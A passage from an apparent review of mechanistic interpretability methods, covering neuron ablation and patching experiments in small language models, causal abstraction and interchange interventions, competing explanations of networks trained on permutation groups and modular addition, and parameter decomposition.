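The comparison shows that these 18 neurons matter more to the answer than a typical set of that size. It does not show whether ten of them would have been enough, whether a different ten would have had the same effect, or whether the neurons hold any information about the film. Yavuz examined these questions with other neurons in much smaller models, so the work neither confirms nor refutes what Goodfire found.

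### Choosing the neurons and measuring their effect

Yavuz measures each answer by its margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer. If *m₀* is the margin in a normal run and *m*(*S*) the margin after an intervention on the set of neurons *S*, the relative effect is

(*m₀* − *m*(*S*)) / *m₀*.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, for example, the effect is 0.75. An effect above 1 means the model now prefers the wrong answer, which Yavuz calls a flip.

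Every intervention overwrites activations only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz replaced the neuron's value with zero, an average, its value on some other prompt (resampling), or its value on a deliberately chosen source prompt (patching).

To find candidates, Yavuz first used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect as

(*a* − *a′*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*,

where *a* is the neuron's activation and *a′* its replacement. Yavuz then measured the real effect of changing neurons one at a time. Each group of 12 consists of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, which lets in some neurons that are weak alone. It may still miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz then tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group.

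### A group that sends almost the same signal for every question

The first study asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin compares the two letters.

| Neurons replaced | Replacement | Median fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | 27% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |
| 12 selected | Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
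| 12 selected | Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| 12 selected | Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The selected group looks well chosen when judged by zeroing alone. The effects of single neurons add up almost perfectly to the effects of subsets (R² = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacts noticeably. The subsets' ranking by strength hardly changes when the question is reworded (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). On ten new questions, zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24%. However, no subset removed even half of the margin, so the model's answers stayed the same.

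Replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions did almost nothing. The two tests give different results because they change the activations by different amounts. A neuron's activation on question *q* is *μ* + *d_q*, where *μ* is its average over the other questions and *d_q* is the part specific to this one. Zeroing removes both parts, whereas substituting the average removes only *d_q*. The typical activation in the group had a size of 2.53 and differed from the average by 0.12, about a twentieth as much. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, substituting the average should have an effect of about a twentieth of 27%, or little more than one percentage point. The effect should be smaller if some of the deviations help the right answer and others hurt it.

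The model's preference for the right answer weakens when this signal disappears, so the model does rely on it. But the signal is nearly the same whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm, so it can't determine which one the model chooses. Neuron 692 in layer 14 was the most influential for all ten questions, and it still was when Yavuz swapped the two options. The group of neurons resembles the constant push that stopped Qwen3.5's reasoning loops more than a store of facts about capitals.

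Yavuz concludes only that there is no evidence that the neurons carry question-specific content. They could still carry information that all the questions share, such as their topic or two-option format, because swapping values between these questions would not reveal it. Testing for shared information would require swapping in values from questions on other topics or in other formats.

This result also complicates the use of transfer to test a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires an effect to carry over to new examples, and this group's effect does so because its signal is nearly the same on every question tested.

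### Turning "Scar" into "Simba"

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba, called the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. Another chain runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. The margin compares the first token of the final answer with the first token of the bridge.

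Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered nearly all the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer. For each model, Yavuz kept the chains that it answered correctly at both steps and in combination, with a margin of at least 1. That left 11 chains for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

In the main intervention, Yavuz ran the first step as a separate question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the combined question. This flipped the answer in 10 of 11 chains in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped it, although Yavuz drew only one random group per chain.

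The patched models' written answers began with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 chains respectively. This count includes "Liverpool, England", which also contains the right answer, but not "Albert Einstein was born", which starts with "Albert" rather than the bridge, "Einstein".

Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so it did more than damage the original answer. But some of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz also patched the same neurons with values from a different chain's combined question, which should not favour the original bridge. The median effects in the three models were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85, about half of those from patching with the matching first-step question (1.52, 1.89 and 1.82). These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Qwen runs from 0.02 to 1.40.

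The rest of the effect depends on the source question, but it may not show how the model takes the intermediate step. The correct answer to the source question is "Simba", and the patch copies activations from the point where the model is about to give that answer. The patch could therefore carry only a signal to output "Simba", without any information about Simba's place in the longer question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked more directly for intermediate steps. In a task where the model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that encode those steps, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

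### How few neurons are enough

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, by chain | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

None of the 28 flipped chains needed all 12 neurons, and eight needed only one. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons.

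In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This is stronger evidence of alternatives than two searches that return different groups, because one search produced the group and Yavuz measured every subset of it under the same conditions. However, Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their effect on the margin and did not check what the model would write. Four subsets that made Qwen write "Simba" all shared the same two neurons.

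A chain without disjoint subsets may still have alternatives elsewhere in the model. In both Llama and Gemma, changing the answer to the *Lion King* question took at least seven of the 12 neurons, so the test could not have found two disjoint subsets. This was Gemma's only flipped chain without a disjoint pair.

The small subsets show that patching a few neurons can make the model answer with the bridge, but they don't show how many neurons the model uses to produce "Scar". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. The two findings are compatible because Yavuz's models already tended to answer with the bridge, and the patched activations came from a question whose correct answer was the bridge.

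### The margin decides whether a group looks redundant

Disjoint flipping subsets, which share no neurons, were much more common when the model had been less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a clean margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. The full group did not flip the answer in four other chains, all with margins of at least 4.6.

Some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If the neurons' effects were additive and none worked against the flip, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group moved the margin by more than 2*m₀*. A group that moves it by 6 logits could contain such a pair when *m₀* is 2, but not when it is 4. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes the alternatives in the three-weight model in the same way.

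The real effects were close to additive, but a subset's effect averaged only about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Because neurons add less as the subset grows, two disjoint subsets can each be sufficient even when the whole group moves the margin by somewhat less than 2*m₀*. The relative effect of the whole group was smallest in Qwen, which also had the fewest chains with disjoint sufficient subsets.

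Yavuz calls the link with confidence exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. The 28 cases also come from fewer than 20 different chains, because several chains appear in more than one model. Chains with low margins may differ from the rest in other ways. Numerical precision adds some uncertainty, since repeated measurements differed by up to 0.5 logits and the study included margins as low as 1.

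We also can't assume that groups in a 32-billion-parameter model would be equally easy to reduce. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

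### What each control can detect

A random-neuron control replaces the chosen neurons with random ones. If these have no effect, the choice of neurons matters. A content-matched control keeps the chosen neurons but replaces their activations with values from comparable questions. If those values don't reproduce the effect, the answer depends on what the neurons carry on this question in particular. The group in the first study passed the first test but failed the second.

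Comparing zeroing with a content-matched replacement can also suggest what kind of signal a neuron carries. If a neuron is active on one question and silent on others, its value from another question is close to zero, so the two interventions do nearly the same thing. If its activation is almost constant, only zeroing has much effect. In the second study, Yavuz also selected groups by the effect of zeroing them. In Qwen, the median effect was 1.31 for zeroing such a group and 1.37 for resampling it from another chain, so these neurons carry something that differs between chains.

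*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating the neurons most important to one domain of tasks harmed performance in that domain more than ablating neurons from other domains did, whether the replacement value was zero, an average or taken from an alternative input. Values from an alternative input did the most damage, probably because they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The first study's result therefore does not hold for zero ablation in general.

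One group affected every capital question, but the groups in Yavuz's second study were tied to their chain. Their ranking of subsets carried over to rewordings of the same question, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. When Yavuz patched the same neurons in a different chain, using that chain's own first-step question, the median effect was only 0.18 in Qwen, 0.09 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma.

The corresponding test for Goodfire's 18 neurons would be to set them to the values they take on a riddle about another film. If they respond specifically to *The Lion King*, this should affect the answer about as much as zeroing them does. If they carry a signal the model needs for riddles in general, the answer should remain "Scar". Yavuz notes that Goodfire does not say in its public account how it removed the neurons or chose the size of the group.

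In a later Goodfire paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) handled generic neurons differently. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. A neuron like 692 might fall into this category if it matters as much on other text as on questions about capitals.

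One of their groups, six neurons in six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping the six plus four always-on neurons and zeroing every other MLP neuron in those layers gave a divergence of only 0.053. The rest of the model stayed intact, so the six are sufficient only for what those MLP layers contribute. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage.

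The comparison across prompts partly substitutes for a content-matched control. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on 10 million new prompts, considering only those where attribution had flagged at least one of a group's neurons. The full community containing these six neurons passed the necessity and sufficiency tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". If the community carried a signal that the model needed for text in general, it would also have passed on many prompts with other endings.

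## Small networks whose rival explanations can be listed or proved

Yavuz could test every subset of twelve neurons, but not every explanation of what those neurons compute. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can list the possible explanations as well as the possible circuits. In somewhat larger networks that have learned a well-understood piece of mathematics, they can sometimes prove from the weights that an explanation accounts for the network's accuracy.

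### Two ways of searching for an explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested two strategies that researchers follow, to see whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability would pick out a single explanation of each network.

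The where-then-what strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave the right answers. They then tried to match each neuron to a logic gate. A gate outputs 0 or 1, but a neuron's activation can be any number, so they needed a cutoff above which an activation counts as 1. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. This neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.25 and an AND gate if it is 0.75.

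The what-then-where strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out. One algorithm for XOR first computes P, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and Q, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. It then outputs 1 if P and Q are both 1. Another algorithm checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

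### Interchange interventions on a two-step function

A neuron's activation may track P even if the rest of the network ignores that neuron. To find out whether the network uses the neuron as the algorithm uses P, researchers make an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. They patch the neuron's activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base.
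2. They make the same swap in the algorithm, taking P from the source and Q from the base.
3. They check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

| Base input | Source input | Variable swapped | P and Q after the swap | Output before | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | P | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Q | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Q | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
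| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | P | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

No ordinary input makes P and Q both 0, so the case in the last row can't be tested by watching the network run on ordinary inputs. An algorithm that outputs 1 whenever P and Q are equal also computes XOR correctly on all four inputs, but it would output 1 in this row.

Each variable has 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

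The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map τ turns the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and the two still correspond after an intervention:

τ(network after intervention *I*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*I*),

where ω(*I*) is the algorithm's counterpart of *I*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not settle where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, does so by giving each variable its own separate group of neurons, with any left over going unused.

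### How many explanations pass

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. With the other strategy, they tried only the two algorithms described above. Both fitted the network, with 159 assignments of steps to neurons achieving an interchange accuracy of 100%.

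These totals overstate the disagreement. A perfect circuit stays perfect when a neuron that does nothing is added, so the totals can include the same small circuit many times within larger ones. Counted the same way, the three-weight model at threshold 1 has six sufficient circuits, but only two are minimal.

Many of the interpretations are also nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The 24 use only six sets of cutoffs, and the four within each set differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of inputs that never reach it. The last row of the table above is an example. Simas's condition rules out similar rivals by letting every combination occur. In the same XOR network, four of the 56 algorithms tried passed the interchange test. They form two pairs whose members differ only by negating intermediate values, and the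 second pair adds a redundant step to the first.

Even after these reductions, six sets of cutoffs remain for one circuit, and that network has 59 perfect circuits. The two algorithms that fit the first network also differ in substance, because they compute different intermediate facts about the input.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. They searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so they undercounted the interpretations. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment.

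Training had mixed effects:

- When a network had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates.
- Training to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.
- Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. But it raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000 and left the number of assignments almost unchanged.
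- Networks trained on unbalanced mixtures of the four inputs had more perfect circuits.

In a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only in the last few layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits there, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should explain why. The barely overlapping circuits in GPT-2 small suggest that it does not.

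### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues accept that having several valid explanations does no harm if the purpose is to predict or control the network. They note that Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their search for directions partly on these grounds in the dispute over interpretability illusions. That defence is reasonable, but it supports only a claim to control the network.

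Méloux and colleagues consider present standards too weak for researchers who want to know which algorithm a network runs. Choosing the smallest circuit would not help much, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, justify whatever it leaves out, and pass several kinds of test. They also concede that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

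*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem, underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, many explanations fit the data, and permitting a narrower class of explanations helps. In overdetermination, the network really has several pathways that are each sufficient. Narrowing the class would then hide some of them, so the remedy is more targeted interventions.

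### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. To find such variables, researchers apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations *h*. They swap some of the coordinates of φ(*h*) and convert the result back:

*h′* = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) of the base, with chosen coordinates taken from φ(*h*) of the source).

If φ is a rotation, swapping one coordinate is the same as patching along one direction. Distributed alignment search trains φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

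Most studies use a linear φ, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
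3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof covers interventions that swap in values arising from real inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Since every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complex enough φ can identify the input from that pattern and map it to the value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

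The second and third assumptions are the most open to question. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely satisfy the second before training if their numbers have unlimited precision. But real models round their numbers. Some may also be unable to produce certain outputs, whatever their activations.

In practice, the maps worked even where the fifth assumption failed. Sutter and colleagues took a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, in which one variable records the order of the names, and fitted it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear φ, interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The algorithm could be aligned even with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps had suggested that the intermediate results were easier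 to find in the early layers, but this difference between layers vanished with nonlinear maps.

An algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step was harder to fit. It stayed near 50% under every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

One of several replies is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map for the indirect-object task failed. This test helps catch maps that memorise, but researchers must choose inputs that differ in the right way, because the original maps worked on held-out sentences with familiar names.

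Another check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which standard methods of analysing brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. If a map scores as well on a random network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

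Researchers can also keep φ linear. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose at roughly the same rate as the model's own, while a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the preference for linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

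The restriction makes sense only if models store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model representing a variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks had provided examples. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of more complex representations and shows that even linear maps can produce errors. In one task, a linear map found a pathway through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to such errors but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

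### Two explanations of networks that multiply permutations

The disputes over logic gates involve many explanations that nobody seriously proposed. In the next case, two teams studied the same kind of network and each believed it had found the algorithm.

A permutation rearranges a set of items, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, which form a group called S₅. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations, *a* and *b*, and output their product *ab*.

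They explained the networks through representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations, so ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*.

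The trace is largest when *c*⁻¹ undoes *ab* exactly, which means that *c* = *ab*.

The evidence looked strong, and the account passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two representations, and Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix ρ(*ab*) from the hidden activations. Removing the part of those activations that corresponded to ρ(*ab*) in the main representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss from guessing (about 4.8). Replacing the relevant activations with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%.

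Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and concluded instead that each neuron checks whether the product belongs to a particular coset. A coset is the set of permutations one gets by multiplying every member of a smaller group inside the main one by the same permutation. Its members share a certain feature, such as sending item 1 to place 5.

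For example, suppose the permutation applied first sends 1 to *k*, and the one applied second sends *k′* to 5. The product sends 1 to 5 exactly when *k* and *k′* are equal. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron receives

*v*(*k′*) − *v*(*k*),

which is zero only if the two match. A neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a second neuron with the signs reversed handles the negative differences. If either is active, the product does not send 1 to 5, and the network favours answers that do not. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and enough of these checks leave only one permutation.

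### The evidence against matrix multiplication

Much of the evidence for the first account fits the second equally well. In the main representation the networks learned, the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹) is one less than the number of items that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. A network that counts the cosets containing both *ab* and *c* will therefore produce logits that look like traces, without multiplying any matrices. The ablations removed the same activations under either account.

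Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, looking for evidence that would distinguish the accounts. In more than 99.2% of the neurons, activations varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most neurons were almost exactly constant within those cosets. Matrix multiplication would not require this. The average correlation between output weights was 81.4% for neurons tied to the same coset, but −0.2% for neurons tied to different cosets of closely related subgroups, even though the latter often shared a representation. The team found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, whose matrices are single numbers that record only whether a permutation is even or odd.

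When Stander and colleagues made each neuron output the absolute value of its input, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this drop, but it makes sense if neurons detect cosets, because an absolute value lets one neuron do what would otherwise take two.

### Proving a bound on accuracy from the weights

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts had described real properties of the weights, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. (This is a different team from Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who were involved in the illusion dispute.)

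Their own explanation uses a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only exchange with one another. For the main representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each ordered pair of vectors, *b* and *b′*, has its own neuron, and all the neurons in the circuit share a fixed vector *a*. For inputs *x* and *y* and a possible answer *z*, the neuron's weights are:

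- *b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* for the first input,
- −*a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b′* for the second input, and
- −*b*ᵀρ(*z*)*b′* for the answer.

Summing these neurons over all the pairs gives a score that depends only on the combination *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹. For the right answer, this combination is always the permutation that changes nothing, so the circuit gives the right answer the same score for every pair of inputs.

A single neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common one and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the former and 100 for the latter.

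To check the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy:

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer those correctly.

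The program does not assume that the explanation is true, so a false explanation can make the bound on accuracy too low but not too high. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations always gives the exact accuracy. The explanation is useful if it gives a good bound with less computation, for instance because the idealised network treats all inputs alike and needs only one check.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The new account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks, and computing it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. For another 45, the new account's bound was 0%, and inspection showed that the weights departed from the explanation, for example because *a* differed between neurons. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, including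 those the new account could not explain.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be true, and the results again seemed to support that account. Interventions can refute an explanation, but an incorrect explanation may therefore still pass them.

A poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account's observations about the weights are true, but they leave many details open, and the program has to assume the worst case for each one. A good bound shows that the explanation includes enough information about the weights to guarantee the answers, though another explanation might do so too.

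The method is also hard to extend. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced it, studied transformers with one attention layer and no MLP that pick the largest of several numbers. There too, bounds took less computation to prove when the model was better understood. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights that follow no pattern, which add up when the proof must allow for the worst case at every step.

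### Clock and pizza networks

The dispute over permutations was about different explanations for the same kind of network. By contrast, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that learn the same task perfectly but solve it in different ways. The task was addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 58, as hours wrap round to 1 after 12.

Both kinds of network place the numbers around a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* sets the spacing. A clock network adds the two angles. Its logit for a possible answer *c* is

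cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is largest when *c* is the sum. A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. Its logit is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and it makes the network less confident when the numbers are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have the centre as their halfway point, so a pizza network cannot distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

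Two measurements based on these formulas should distinguish pizza networks from clock networks. Gradient symmetry compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses should match in a pizza network, which averages its inputs first, and differ in a clock network, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among inputs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its spread over all inputs. It is low if the logit depends mainly on the difference.

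| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in all its logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The result was convincing because they compared the clock with a specific rival. On its own, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the clock, since the two formulas share a factor.

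Attention makes it easy for a network to multiply, but a pizza network does not need to multiply. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with progressively less constant attention and more ordinary attention, the algorithm changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and many used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

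Zhong and colleagues checked one step of the pizza account, in which the MLP doubles an angle, by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this confirms what the MLP computes but does not explain how it does so.

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions how different the two kinds of network are. It describes both as performing an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network outputs the number common to these sets. This description is compatible with the measurements above because it is coarser, but the finer description is still needed to predict some of the networks' mistakes. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero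 for certain values of *a* − *b*, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

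## Splitting a network's weights into candidate mechanisms

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains the components so that each input needs only a few of them. Researchers hope that these few are the mechanisms at work on that input. The method doesn't require candidate algorithms, whereas Zhong and colleagues started from two and tested which one fitted each network. It also doesn't require researchers to pick out a set of heads, neurons or weights first, as they did in most of the other cases.

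### Components that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as

θ ≈ *P₁* + *P₂* + … + *P_C*,

where every component *P_c* is as long as θ. A component can therefore include small parts of many weights in several layers, and two components can share a weight. If a weight is 5, for example, one component could hold 3 of it and another 2.

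Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism. Braun and colleagues expect that mechanism to be one vector in weight space. Changing the weights along this vector should alter the network's output when it uses the fact, but removing the vector should not affect its output on any other input.

Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

1. The first loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
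2. For each input *x*, gradients estimate how much each component affects the output. The network then runs with only the sum of the highest-scoring components, κ(*x*), as its weights. The second loss is the distance between this output and the original one, *D*(*f*(*x*; θ), *f*(*x*; κ(*x*))).
3. The third loss penalises complicated components. It adds up |λ|ᵖ, with *p* between 0 and 1, over the singular values λ of the matrices in the components that the input uses. This approximates the total rank of those matrices, which counts the independent directions they read and write.

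Without the third loss, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution. Without the first loss, the components could reproduce the network's outputs using weights unrelated to the network's. Braun and colleagues call the first property faithfulness, which here concerns the weights, whereas a circuit's faithfulness concerns its outputs. Even with all three losses, the selected components might reach the right output by a different computation from the network's, so in some experiments the team also trained them to match its hidden activations.

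One of their tests used a toy model that squeezes its inputs into a smaller number of hidden values and then reconstructs them. For an input *x*, it outputs

ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Only a few inputs are active at a time, and each column of *W* handles one of them, so the columns are the known mechanisms.

For example, suppose *W* stores five inputs in two hidden values, its columns are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and every bias is −0.31. If input 2 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, then *W*ᵀ*Wx* is 1 at output 2, 0.31 at two of the other outputs and −0.81 at the remaining two. After the bias and the ReLU, output 2 is 0.69 and the rest are 0. A component that contains only column 2 gives 1 at output 2 and 0 elsewhere before the bias and the ReLU, so the final outputs are the same. Studying the two hidden values separately would not reveal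 this structure, because each helps to store several inputs.

The method put each column into its own component, with only a small error. It also recovered the known mechanisms in two other toy models, one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers.

### Removing the other components in any combination

A second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix *W* into rank-one subcomponents *U_cV_c*ᵀ instead of using components that span the whole network. Each subcomponent reads from one direction, *V_c*, and writes to another, *U_c*. A separate network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance *g_c* for every token. An importance of 0 means removing the subcomponent should not change the output, and 1 means it has to stay.

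To test these predictions, the method rebuilds the matrix as

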